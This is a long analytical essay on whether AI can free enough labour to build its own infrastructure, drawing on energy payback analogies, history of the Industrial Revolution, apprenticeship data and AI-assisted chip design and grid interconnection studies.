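If the hardware lasts five years and the rest of the site lasts twenty, keeping the gigawatt running takes the equivalent of 15,000 to 48,000 people working permanently on replacements. R is above 1 if the gigawatt frees more people than that for work in the supply chain, on top of the staff who run it. Epoch AI's counts at Abilene imply roughly 330,000 chips per gigawatt, so every 7 to 22 chips must free one worker for the supply chain.

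That does not sound impossible. But if only a tenth of freed workers can do the building work, the gigawatt has to free between 150,000 and 480,000 people, or roughly 0.5 to 1.5 workers per chip. The calculation leaves out power plants and the construction of chip plants, which would raise the requirement. Chips used to train new models or generate images for personal use also count towards the total but don't directly free any workers. There seems to be no good measurement of how many workers a gigawatt of AI currently frees, so R could be above or below 1.

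### When there is nobody left to free

Even with R = 2, growth of 20% a year can't continue forever, because freed labour cannot exceed the workforce. Suppose AI can take over the jobs of a million people. With n = 1, one million units free all of these people. At that point, 800,000 of them build 400,000 units a year, while 200,000 units wear out. Additional units free no one else, so the number of builders stays at 800,000. Capacity keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and levels off at two million units, when 400,000 wear out each year.

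In general, capacity stops growing at R times the level that frees the last worker. Better construction methods raise this ceiling. If a unit took one worker-year to build, for example, R would be 4 and the ceiling would be four million units. Recruiting more people also raises it. Units added after the last worker is freed may do valuable work that no person did before, such as running more medical simulations, but they don't increase the supply of builders.

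The ceiling goes away only if machines do the building. A robot that pulls cable lowers b, the human labour in each unit. One could instead count it as freeing an electrician for another site, but not as both. If machines took over every building task, including those at the mines and chip plants, b would fall to zero and the size of the workforce would no longer limit growth, though land, energy and materials still would. If people still had to do even one essential task, b would stay above zero and the ceiling would remain, though it might be very high.

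### Robots that build robots

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, derive a threshold for this case. They count humanoid robots as a population, with a for the number in service in billions, and define a production–feedback number:

P = (r/δ) × exp(Ka)

Here r is the rate at which each robot adds new robots through the whole robot-run production chain, and δ is the fraction of robots that retire each year. (In the paper, both symbols have subscripts.) The ratio r/δ is the number of new robots that an average robot adds over its life, so it plays the same role as R. Because robots do the building, the formula has no p, and the size of the human workforce doesn't set a ceiling. When P is above 1, robots make new ones faster than old ones retire.

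The remaining factor, exp(Ka), allows each robot's productivity to change as the population grows. If K is positive, robots become more productive as their numbers grow, perhaps because they can share specialised factories. With r/δ = 0.9 and K = 0.1, a population below about 1.05 billion cannot replace itself but a larger one can, so ordinary manufacturing might start the loop by building more robots than that. If K is negative, perhaps because materials run short, growth eventually stops. With r/δ = 1.2 and K = −0.1, the population would level off at about 1.8 billion.

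This robot-run channel is hypothetical. Zaccone and colleagues fitted only the ordinary channel, in which people organise the manufacturing, and most of the data they used came from forecasts: an estimated 10,000 humanoids in 2025, a projected billion in 2050, and a US adoption scenario from the bank Morgan Stanley for the years between. In their baseline, r is zero and robots do not outnumber people by 2100.

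They then calculated how productive robots would have to be at making robots to change that result. If this production began in 2050, with a ten-year service life and K = 0, each robot would have to add 0.13 robots a year, or 1.3 over its lifetime, for robots to equal people in number by 2100. When they varied the assumptions across 4,096 combinations, the median requirement was about 2.1 new robots per lifetime. These figures are requirements for a robot majority and don't indicate whether robots will meet them.

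A single value of r also hides most of the difficulty because, as Zaccone and colleagues point out, it combines mining, energy, component making, chip production, assembly and logistics. Full autonomy would require robots to do all of this work. A factory where humanoids assemble other humanoids from chips and motors that people made uses less human labour per robot, but is still far from P = 1. Their count also excludes industrial robot arms, although any robot-run factory would probably rely on them heavily, so it would be hard to say how much of its output to credit to the humanoids.

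*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the same question in financial terms. It assumes that a robot able to replace a $50,000-a-year manual worker could work around the clock and would therefore earn its owner at least $250,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in under six months. The robots' earnings could then pay for doubling their number within months, if factories could build them that fast.

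The labour payback time could be short too. These returns imply a price of a little over $100,000, and electrical equipment supports about seven jobs per $1 million of output, so making the robot would take less than one worker-year. Even if it replaced only one person, it would save that much labour within a year. But both payback times assume that the robot can do the job. The financial payback time, unlike the labour one, also doesn't account for who would make more robots. Earnings can buy them only if workers can be found to make them, or if the robots already can.

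### Energy industries that used up their own output

Energy analysts met a similar problem decades ago, since it takes energy to build a power station. *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology* (Pearce, 2008) treats all nuclear plants as one large plant that has to supply the energy for its own expansion. If the industry grows by a fraction r each year, and a plant takes T years to generate as much energy as it uses over its life cycle, then expansion uses a fraction rT of the industry's output. When r = 1/T, expansion uses all of it. For example, if T is five years, an industry that grows by 20% a year supplies no net energy, and one that grows faster consumes more than it produces. This is usually called energy cannibalism.

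Pearce calculated that nuclear power would have to grow by 10.5% a year from 2010 to 2050 to replace most fossil fuel and meet new demand. With a payback time of ten years, the break-even growth rate is 10% a year. This comparison depends heavily on the payback time, and the estimates Pearce used for uranium ore of 0.1% grade range from 1.5 to 12 years in Europe and from 5.5 to 92 years in the United States. Pearce also noted that the greenhouse gas balance improves as the industry grows, because each new plant draws on a cleaner energy supply.

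The same arithmetic applies to labour. If automated capacity grows at rate g, builders must add g + d units each year for every unit in service, which takes b(g + d) worker-years. With the numbers used earlier, an industry growing by 30% a year employs as many people in construction as it frees. At 100% a year, it employs 2.4 construction workers for each person it frees. A fast enough boom therefore worsens a labour shortage even when R is 2, and the shortage eases only once growth slows. Rising wages for skilled trades around data centre projects could reflect such a boom, but they could also reflect an R far below 1.

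*Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013) describes work by Michael Dale and Sally Benson at Stanford University, who found that the solar industry had run an energy deficit since 2000. Around 2008, it consumed 75% more energy than its panels generated. By 2012 it had probably moved into surplus, mainly because manufacturers had cut the energy needed per panel by using thinner silicon wafers and less refined materials and by reducing waste.

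Dale and Benson also considered a scenario in which solar panels supplied 10% of the world's electricity by 2020. At the 2013 payback time, making new panels would have taken about 9% of the world's electricity, nearly all that existing panels produced. If the energy needed per panel kept falling at its recent pace, it would have taken less than 2%. So an energy deficit during rapid growth shows little about whether an industry will later produce a surplus. In 2025, solar generated 6.7% of US electricity, according to the University of Michigan Center for Sustainable Systems' *Solar PV Energy Factsheet*.

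Solar manufacturers could run an energy deficit for over a decade because coal and gas plants supplied the difference. AI companies can likewise draw workers from other industries, as long as those industries can spare them. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because solar electricity can run almost any factory that makes panels, so the equivalent of p is high, while p may be low for labour. Panels also have decades to generate the energy used to make them, while a server that becomes obsolete after five years has much less time to save the labour used to build it.

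Cheaper equipment may not help as much as expected, either. Golden reports that installation, wiring, permits and other items outside the panels' solar cells made up a third of a solar system's cost but only 13% of the energy that went into it. A company that focuses on cutting costs may therefore do little to shorten its energy payback time. The same could happen with labour in AI. If Nvidia cut its prices by accepting a smaller profit margin, compute would become cheaper but b would not change.

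### Steam engines and the coal that ran them

The coal-burning engines that drained coal mines are perhaps the clearest historical case of machines helping to supply their own input. Thomas Newcomen developed this type of engine in 1712, and it let miners dig deeper, according to National Museums Scotland's *The Newcomen engine and its role in Britain's Industrial Revolution*. *The Triumvirate* (2021) describes how the loop expanded. Later engines blew fresh air into the shafts and lifted ore from iron mines, coal fuelled iron smelting while steam engines worked the bellows, and some of the iron went into new engines.

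This loop was well above its threshold for fuel, because an engine at a good pit gave access to far more coal than it burned. It was far below the threshold for labour. The engine took over pumping from horses and people, but miners still cut the coal by hand and craftsmen still built the engines. The number of Newcomen engines in use across Europe grew quickly, from one to at least 100 in the 17 years to 1729, but people made every one of them. By the early twentieth century, British coal mining employed more than a million people. AI could likewise sustain the loop for design work or electricity while still depending on human electricians.

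The coal loop could also run short of deposits. *Energy and Growth* (Lemoine, 2025) models an economy that reinvests energy in opening new deposits. If people use up deposits faster than they find new ones, the economy can have surplus energy with no use for it except consumption. Energy production then declines along with the deposits. The labour model above has no such limit, because it assumes that freed workers always have materials to build with. If turbines or memory chips are scarce, the extra builders have to wait for deliveries, and actual growth is slower than the formula predicts, however high R is.

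### Britain's escape from dependence on land

The Industrial Revolution is the best-measured case of an economy becoming less dependent on an input that had held it back. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates how much less Britain depended on land once it had coal and steam power. The estimated output elasticity of land, the percentage by which output would rise if the amount of land rose by 1%, fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860.

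They inferred this mainly from rents. Population and capital grew enormously after 1760, and if land had remained as important as before, competition for it should have driven rents up sharply, but they rose only modestly. If an economy doubles its labour and capital on the same amount of land, its output rises by 38% at an elasticity of 0.54 and by 64% at 0.29.

The falling importance of land changes the usual account of the period. Bouscasse and colleagues needed productivity growth of 16% a decade to explain the early nineteenth century when they assumed that land stayed equally important, but only 5% when they let its importance fall. They attribute the fall to steam and coal, and the energy figures they reproduce support this. Energy use in England and Wales rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850. Coal supplied about 96% of the increase, while firewood use fell to a tenth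 of its former level.

AI might reduce the economy's dependence on labour as coal reduced its dependence on land, and Britain's experience shows that growth can speed up considerably when an economy finds a way around its scarcest input. But the British economy did not cross a threshold like R = 1. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, adding labour and capital to a fixed amount of land raises output less than proportionally unless the elasticity of output with respect to land falls to zero. That elasticity had fallen by about half after a century, so Britain still needed rising productivity to keep growing. Productivity had also begun to grow around 1600, long before steam power mattered much.

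Trade could also explain the rents. In this period, Britain imported more and more food and cotton grown on land in other countries. These imports would have held down British rents even if production as a whole needed as much land as ever. The model does not treat coal as a separate input, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the fall in land's importance came from coal and how much from trade.

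Coal also had an advantage that AI so far lacks. A mine takes up very little land, so digging more coal hardly added to the land shortage that coal relieved. But building a data centre adds to the labour shortage that it might later relieve.

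## Can workers freed by AI build its infrastructure?

AI could supply builders without robots if people who would have done office work became electricians, line workers or chip-plant technicians instead. The United States probably has enough people who could make that switch. But its registered construction apprenticeships produce fewer than 50,000 qualified workers a year for all types of projects, and that number grows slowly.

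### How much labour has AI freed?

American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours (Meng and Chen, 2026, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*). Across roughly 150 million employed adults under 65, that equals the hours of 2.1 to 3.3 million full-time jobs. But the average worker saves less than an hour a week, and another industry can use the labour only when an employer cuts a job or leaves one unfilled.

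Several studies have found little sign that AI is putting people out of work. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear effect on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that the unemployment rate of recent graduates, whom many people consider the most vulnerable group, did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees.

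Meng and Chen argue that results like these rule out less than they seem to. People save about 0.36 hours for each hour they use AI. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison and found that the data were compatible with a fall of up to 0.39%, so they are consistent with both no job losses and job losses that match every hour saved. The calculation assumes that all occupations respond to AI in the same way, which they probably don't.

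There is more evidence of an effect on hiring. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would imply, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, but warn that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of it. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) similarly found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people take longer to find work, and not because they leave or lose jobs more often.

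AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural*, calculate that workers in occupations less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall in job finding since mid-2023. Job postings in highly exposed occupations also peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, according to research reviewed in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). So 1.5 million is probably near the upper limit for the number of workers AI has freed, and it may have freed almost nobody. If a tenth of those 1.5 million entered the right trades, they would more than meet the need for 140,000 extra skilled workers in CSIS's high case.

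Slower hiring also affects who is available. Meng and Chen cite a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other work. Workers that young have decades of work ahead and little pay to give up, so they can switch occupations more easily than a 50-year-old clerk. But young workers in these occupations also fell behind around the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, so the gap may not be due to AI.

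### From an office to a building site

*She went to college to become a social worker* (Hsu, 2026) describes college graduates who have turned to electrical and other apprenticeships for job security, and Marketplace interviewed a graduate in Washington state who did the same (*AI is pushing young people toward the trades*, 2025). There seems to be no count of how many people have made this move, or of how many did so because of AI. A count of direct moves would also miss chains of job changes, such as when a warehouse worker becomes an electrician and an unemployed graduate takes the warehouse job.

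Many people who start an apprenticeship never finish. *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* covers 335,212 construction apprentices between 2012 and 2023. By the end of that period, 24.8% had completed their programmes, 40.1% had cancelled and 35.0% were still training. The 24.8% figure is too low as a forecast, since many of those still training will finish. Among people who started an apprenticeship in any occupation in 2017, 46.8% finished within six years, according to the non-profit Social Finance. Statistics Canada reports that about two in five apprentices in Canada drop out, more than the share who qualify. These figures cover many trades, and completion rates for electricians may be higher or lower.

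The work is physically hard, and CSIS notes that many tradespeople retire in their late fifties, so someone who starts an apprenticeship at 45 might work for less than ten years after qualifying. Moving for work can be difficult too. Many states license electricians themselves, and CSIS recommends that states agree to recognise each other's licences. It also finds that housing near the busiest data centre regions can cost more than an apprentice can afford.

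Pay is a smaller obstacle for the young than for people who already have an office career. A 22-year-old apprentice in Virginia told Fortune (2026) that they earned about $42,000 in the first year and would earn around $71,000 on qualifying. If pay rises evenly over four years, someone who leaves a $60,000 office job will be about $28,500 behind on qualifying and will need almost three more years to catch up. Someone who leaves an $80,000 job will be $108,500 behind and will still earn less than before. If they instead earned $100,000 after qualifying, the middle of CSIS's range for electricians with data centre experience, they would catch up in a little over five years. Fortune (2026) also reports that three young electricians at a Texas data centre told the television presenter Mike Rowe they earned $240,000 to $280,000, but such wages are a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect.

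These calculations compare entering a trade with staying in a job the person could have kept. Someone who has looked for office work for a year without success gives up much less by entering a trade. The pay difference needed to draw people in therefore varies from person to person, and there seems to be no good estimate of how many would move at each level of pay.

### Training programmes: pledges and graduates

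Technology companies have announced large training programmes but published few results. Meta launched America's Workforce Academy in June 2026 with $115 million. According to Entrepreneur, the five-week course is free, pays for travel and lodging, provides a daily stipend and guarantees graduates a job on a Meta data centre site. Meta's *America's Workforce Academy* (2026) lists Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas as the pilot states. Meta did not answer when Fortune (2026) asked how many people it planned to train. Construction Executive's *ABC Celebrates First Meta America's Workforce Academy (Fiber Tech) Graduation* (2026) reports that the first graduates, in August, were just over 55 fibre technicians who had trained for four weeks. That is enough time to learn to install fibre-optic cable but not to qualify as an electrician.

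Google's *Growing the next generation of American workers* promises to help prepare more than 300,000 people, with $50 million for training organisations that work with 14 unions. That is about $170 a person, although earlier grants also count towards the total. CSIS estimates that a single training centre with the right electrical or cooling equipment costs $5 million to $10 million. Google's money may improve courses for people who would have trained anyway, which would be useful but add few workers.

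According to the electricians' union, IBEW, about $20 million of the $50 million goes to the Electrical Training Alliance, the training partner of the union and its employers. The alliance had already received $15.75 million from Google in early 2025. Google expects the funding to help train more than 1,700 apprentices in Texas by 2030, roughly doubling the state's projected supply of new electricians. The only result Google mentions so far is that its grant is "helping thousands of apprentices". The company has since added a target of helping 25,000 veterans, service members and military spouses enter skilled trades, Revell (2026) reports in *Google partners with veterans groups to help 25,000 enter skilled trades careers*.

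Ordinary apprenticeships still train far more people. Natasha Sherwood testified to Congress that the Independent Electrical Contractors, a trade association, had 21,605 apprentices in 2025, or 15% of all electrician apprentices, which implies about 144,000 nationwide. Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that about 250,000 registered apprentices across all construction trades yielded 40,000 to 45,000 qualified workers in fiscal 2023, according to Walls & Ceilings' *Government-Registered Apprenticeship Programs Not Meeting Construction Needs*. If electricians qualify at the same rate, registered programmes produce 23,000 to 26,000 a year, compared with about 81,000 openings. Employers presumably fill many of the other openings with people who trained outside these programmes or moved from another employer.

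According to the Independent Electrical Contractors association, the number of people completing construction apprenticeships each year has grown since 2020, by 48% in non-union programmes and 21.7% in union ones. The association's members run non-union programmes, so it has an interest in the comparison, but completions grew in both, and that growth began well before most of the technology companies' pledges.

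### Migrants, older workers and other industries

Migration is the quickest way to add experienced workers, because another country has already trained them. CSIS recommends it as a short-term measure, along with skills tests and short courses to help foreign tradespeople qualify for American licences. But *The U.S. construction industry’s need for labor is soaring* (Ma, 2026) reports that President Trump's immigration crackdown has largely cut off a traditional source of construction workers. The Associated General Contractors, an employers' group, says this has worsened the shortage and delayed projects. In 2025, 92% of the construction firms that were hiring told the group they had trouble finding qualified people. That figure doesn't separate the effect of enforcement from those of retirement and the data centre boom, and there seems to be no estimate of how much the crackdown has reduced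 the data centre workforce.

Migration can also move a shortage from one country to another. An electrician who leaves Mexico for Texas is no longer available to the Mexican factories that make servers for American data centres.

Later retirement could add many workers. Ma reports that the Associated Builders and Contractors attributes most of the industry's need for new workers in 2026 to retirements. If each of the roughly 20,000 American electricians who retire every year worked one year longer, the country would have about 20,000 more at any time. That is over twice the number needed on site to build 50 gigawatts of data centres in five years at CSIS's rate. Many would refuse or be physically unable to continue. CSIS suggests that some early retirees could teach instead, and a good instructor may add more to the workforce by teaching than by working one more year on a building site.

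The staffing company Kelly Services advises data centre employers to recruit from telecoms companies and grid operators (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). Telecoms technicians already know how to install fibre. But grid operators need their own engineers and line workers to connect data centres, so hiring them away could lengthen the wait for power.

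### Would higher pay end the shortage?

An economist might reasonably say that electricians are scarce only at the current wage. Many people want these jobs. Meta received 35,000 applications in seven days for an earlier fibre course, according to Entrepreneur. Nearly 1,000 people came to one recruitment event held by an electricians' union in Ohio, as America's Work Force Radio's *Dorsey Hager talks record apprenticeship outreach, data center momentum* (2026) reports. Enrolment in two-year colleges that focus on trades has risen by almost 20% since 2020, according to Marketplace.

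But these numbers also suggest that a lack of applicants is not limiting the supply of workers. *The Real AI Talent War Is for Plumbers and Electricians* reports that apprenticeship programmes get many more applications than they have places, and that they base admissions on how many union members they expect to retire. Apprentices learn on working sites beside experienced tradespeople, but data centre contractors have tight schedules and are less willing to risk a beginner's mistakes. Britain has a similar problem. *Electrical skills gap widens as apprenticeship starts drop* reports that fewer than one in five people on government-funded classroom courses for electricians went on to an apprenticeship or skilled job in 2025/26. Higher wages would attract more applicants in both countries but would not create places for them.

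Higher pay for instructors could create more training places. CSIS calls the lack of instructors perhaps the most acute limit on training, and based on its salary figures, an electrician gives up $30,000 to $50,000 a year to teach. Paying 1,000 instructors an extra $40,000 each would cost $40 million a year. By the Carnegie Endowment's estimate, a one-year delay to a single 100-megawatt data centre costs more than ten times as much. The instructor shortage is therefore largely due to low pay, and technology companies could afford to end much of it.

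Higher pay can't shorten an electrician's training. An apprentice who starts in 2027 will qualify in 2031 or 2032, and can do useful work before then only if experienced people are available to supervise. Unions and contractors also have reason to expand apprenticeships slowly, because apprentices they take on during the boom may qualify after it has ended. Higher pay will probably bring in enough people over ten years, but over the next four or five, the supply of fully qualified electricians depends mostly on migration, retirement and the number of people who have already started training.

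### The usable share of freed labour

No one can yet give a measured range for p, the share of freed workers who can do building work, because no one knows how many people AI has freed or what they did next. The share also differs between jobs. Office workers might move fairly easily into planning grid connections, and factory or labouring jobs often need only weeks of training. But the skilled trades matter most, because the loop needs enough workers in every trade.

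For those trades, training capacity sets a rough upper limit on p. If the United States doubled the number of people who complete construction apprenticeships, it would add 45,000 a year. If people freed by AI took every extra place, p would be 45% if AI freed 100,000 people a year and 4.5% if it freed a million. If AI caused the whole white-collar gap, and the gap opened after April 2023, AI has freed about 400,000 people a year, which gives 11%. The true figure would be lower, since many of the new workers would build houses and hospitals.

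p is fixed in the earlier model, but with a limited number of training places, p falls as AI frees more people. If AI freed ten times as many office workers and p fell to a tenth of its former value, the number of new electricians would stay the same.

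## How much does AI already speed up design, planning and permits?

AI can also help build its infrastructure without anyone changing jobs, by doing some of the design and planning work that engineers and officials do now. The largest measured saving so far is in grid studies, where software cut one stage from over two years to about 90 days. There is little sign yet that this makes power plants start up sooner, because many then wait for equipment, permits or power lines. Software that gets more out of existing chips and grids has produced smaller gains, but it requires almost no construction.

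### When a faster task opens a site sooner

Suppose software cuts a data centre's grid study from a year to one month. If nothing else runs alongside the study, the site opens eleven months sooner. But if the developer orders a transformer on the day the study begins, and the transformer takes three years to arrive, the faster study doesn't change the opening date.

The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Shortening a task on this path brings the opening forward until another chain becomes the longest. If the transformer took six months instead of three years, for example, the faster study would save six months. Shortening any other task only lowers costs, though the engineers who finish early can start another project.

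The time saved depends on the order of the tasks as well as their length. A cautious developer may not pay for a transformer until the study shows what the connection will cost. The two waits then run one after the other and add up to four years, so the faster study saves the full eleven months.

### Chip design

Google's AlphaChip arranges the large blocks of circuitry on a chip, such as memory. It places them one at a time and learns which layouts work well from the scores they receive, a method called reinforcement learning. Google says it used AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips, called TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports Google's claim that the system saved thousands of hours of human effort per generation.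 The chip designer MediaTek says in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* that it has extended the technique for its own chips.

Outside researchers have disputed AlphaChip's advantage over other tools for years. According to *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Google's 2021 paper in *Nature* left out critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared Google's public code with several alternatives, including simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. They used a commercial design tool to finish the layouts and measure each chip's power use, speed and area. They say nobody has yet confirmed Google's claims about how well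 AlphaChip handles larger designs or how much it gains from practising on other chips first (pre-training).

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that the tests in a critical 2023 conference paper did not follow their method as described in *Nature*. The three work or have worked at Google and helped create AlphaChip. Public test results could settle much of the argument, but Google did not provide any when *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, asked for them. The magazine also reports that critics have produced data in which AlphaChip does worse than many other tools. Google's use of the layouts in real chips shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but not that engineers with other software would have done worse or taken longer.

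Researchers have not settled on AlphaChip's approach either. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises it for learning too little from each attempt, and favours systems that learn what makes a good layout from experts' examples.

Even if Google's claim is right, the labour saved is tiny compared with what AI infrastructure needs. Ten thousand hours is five worker-years, while a one-gigawatt data centre takes at least 150,000 worker-years by the earlier rough count. Faster design matters more if it brings a better chip into use sooner.

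More recently, OpenAI took Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, from concept to a design ready for manufacture in nine months, according to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026). OpenAI called this the fastest chip design ever, but its co-founder Greg Brockman credited AI with saving only weeks, so the short schedule must have been mostly due to other causes. Engineers had already optimised the components, and the AI model searched for better combinations of settings. Brockman also said that the AI made parts of the chip significantly smaller.

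Shrinking a chip could add more compute than designing it faster. If a chip's area falls by 5%, a silicon wafer holds roughly 5% more chips, and the plant needs no new machines. In 2023, the memory maker SK Hynix reported a 5% reduction for one chip it designed with DSO.ai, an AI tool sold by the software company Synopsys. The extra chips are useful only if the manufacturer can also get enough memory and advanced packaging, which are both scarce.

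### Chip manufacture

Before a plant can make a new chip, engineers have to calculate the patterns on its masks, the plates that control where light prints circuits onto silicon. Nvidia said in 2024 that its cuLitho software let 350 systems with its H100 chips replace 40,000 systems with ordinary processors, and that generative AI then doubled the speed of the process. Most of this gain therefore came from moving the calculation to faster chips. Nvidia sells those chips, so it benefits from a favorable comparison, but TSMC has adopted the software. Faster mask calculations can get a new design into production sooner, but they do little to increase the output of a plant that is already busy with existing designs.

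Yield, the share of finished chips that work, affects output more directly. If software that spots defects raised a plant's yield from 80% to 84%, the plant would get 5% more working chips from the same wafers. Software that predicts machine failures can also raise output by keeping the plant running. Chipmakers usually keep their yields secret, so outsiders can rarely check how much AI contributes.

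### Grid studies

Before a new power plant connects to the grid, the grid operator studies whether the existing lines can carry its output and which upgrades the plant's owner must pay for. Data centres benefit indirectly, because they need the power these plants will produce.

MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has automated the first of its three study phases with SUGAR, software from Pearl Street. The software builds a model of the grid with the proposed plants added, finds the lines that would overload, chooses upgrades and estimates their cost. MISO previously did much of this by hand.

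The best outside review is *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026), written by consultants for Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy trade association whose members want faster connections. It reports that the first phase took about 90 days for the projects in MISO's 2023 group, compared with more than two years for earlier groups.

That comparison probably overstates the software's effect. The 2023 group had 351 requests, fewer than half of the 778 in the 2022 group, and large groups are harder to study. MISO had raised its fees and penalties, and about half of the projects withdrew before the first phase began. MISO's timetable also allows only about 100 days for this phase, according to Westphal (2025), in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*. The automation brought a badly delayed process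 back to its planned speed, but Pearl Street had expected to cut the study from several months to one day, according to pv magazine USA's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* (2024).

SUGAR's calculations seem reliable. Westphal, a manager at MISO, says that it found more than 99% of the grid constraints that the operator's existing software had identified in an earlier study. But developers, who have money at stake, must decide whether to continue based on SUGAR's estimates of upgrade costs. Some told Campbell and colleagues that these estimates were less certain than those from other tools. If later phases have to correct them, some of the time saved will be lost.

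How much of this counts as AI is also debatable. MISO and Pearl Street wrote explicit rules for choosing upgrades, so at least that part of SUGAR is closer to ordinary automation than to a model that learns from data.

MISO's full process should take about a year but has been taking three to four. When a project drops out, other projects may have to take on its share of the upgrades, and MISO has to study those projects again. Even if no study were repeated and the first phase took one day, MISO's timetable would still allow 273 days for the two later phases and negotiating an agreement.

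The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid on much of the Great Plains, reports smaller savings. Automation cut the time to build its basic grid models from twelve weeks to two, and a new online system cut the time to handle each application from ten hours to five. Saving five hours on each of the 345 projects in its 2024 group comes to about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work for one person. The ten weeks saved on the models matter more, because the study cannot start until they are ready. SPP credits its software with helping to clear its backlog, but it also stopped taking new applications for a time.

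### Google's tool for reading applications

PJM, the largest US grid operator, uses HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, to check applications from power plant developers. Google promised in *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* that Tapestry's tools would greatly reduce the time needed to process applications.

Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that HyperQ goes through applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, a job that normally takes weeks. For example, HyperQ checks the required proof that developers have the right to use their site and flags possible gaps for staff to examine (Khan, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, 2026). Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, says that this frees staff for other work but does not say how much time it saves. PJM will evaluate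 HyperQ's effect during the current round of studies (PJM, *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026).

HyperQ does not appear to have brought those studies forward by much, if at all. PJM had planned to review the applications in 91 days. It took 98, from the application deadline on 27 April to 3 August, when it announced which projects had qualified. PJM had received 811 applications, so the tool may well have helped staff to keep roughly to schedule. But even if the review had taken only a week, the new studies would have had to wait, because PJM planned to start them only after developers in the previous group had reached a decision point in July.

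The studies also take much longer than the review. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives average times of 120, 183 and 152 days for the three phases of an earlier round, or 455 days in total. AI would have to speed up the engineering studies as well as the review to shorten the process substantially.

### What happens after the studies

As of June 2026, Campbell and colleagues had found no strong evidence that American power plants were connecting to the grid faster. PJM has 51 gigawatts of projects with signed connection agreements, but says that many are not being built or are waiting for state permits and equipment. It connected only about 2.1 gigawatts in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. At that rate, the signed projects alone would take about 24 years to connect.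 In October 2025, MISO had another 59.2 gigawatts of projects that had agreements but were not yet running.

Both operators track why projects fall behind after the studies. At PJM, permits accounted for 29% of changes to construction schedules from 2023 to 2025 and supply chains for 23%. MISO attributed about 40% of delays to the companies that own the power lines, 18% to regulation and 8% to supply chains. The line owners have to design and build the upgrades required by the studies, so some of their delay is also desk work, but MISO's figures do not separate design from construction.

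Faster studies are therefore unlikely to add much power in the next few years. They could still matter later, because slow studies cause some of the delays that follow them. In MISO's figures, contracts for selling power account for another 11% of delays, and Campbell and colleagues note that developers often have to renegotiate these contracts because the queue took so long.

GridLab's *PJM’s Queue “Progress” Is Actually a 25 GW Indictment* reports that developers of 533 projects applied in 2020 and 2021, but second-phase results did not arrive until June 2026, by which time 255 had withdrawn. Some of those would have failed anyway, since developers often apply before they know whether a site is affordable. Others might be producing power now if their developers had received an answer in 2022.

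### Permits and nuclear licences

Permit applications look well suited to language models because they consist largely of long documents. The US Department of Energy forecasts that such models could improve both project design and government review, but faster paperwork would not remove every obstacle. Campbell and colleagues cite research finding that at least 30% of large US wind and solar projects between 2018 and 2023 were cancelled while seeking a site and permits, largely because of local opposition and zoning laws. A better application may resolve some objections, but a county that has banned wind farms can still refuse it.

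Nuclear licensing involves even more documents. In 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, began working with Microsoft on software that assembles the engineering and safety reports for licence applications. People then check these reports.

If such software had halved the licensing time for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, it would have saved at most two years out of about fifteen. Their owners applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, and the reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Smaller reactors might be quicker to build, which would make licensing a larger part of the schedule. PJM's current round includes 24 nuclear projects with a combined capacity of 17.3 gigawatts, so the possible benefit is large, but it is unlikely to arrive this decade.

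### More from the equipment already in place

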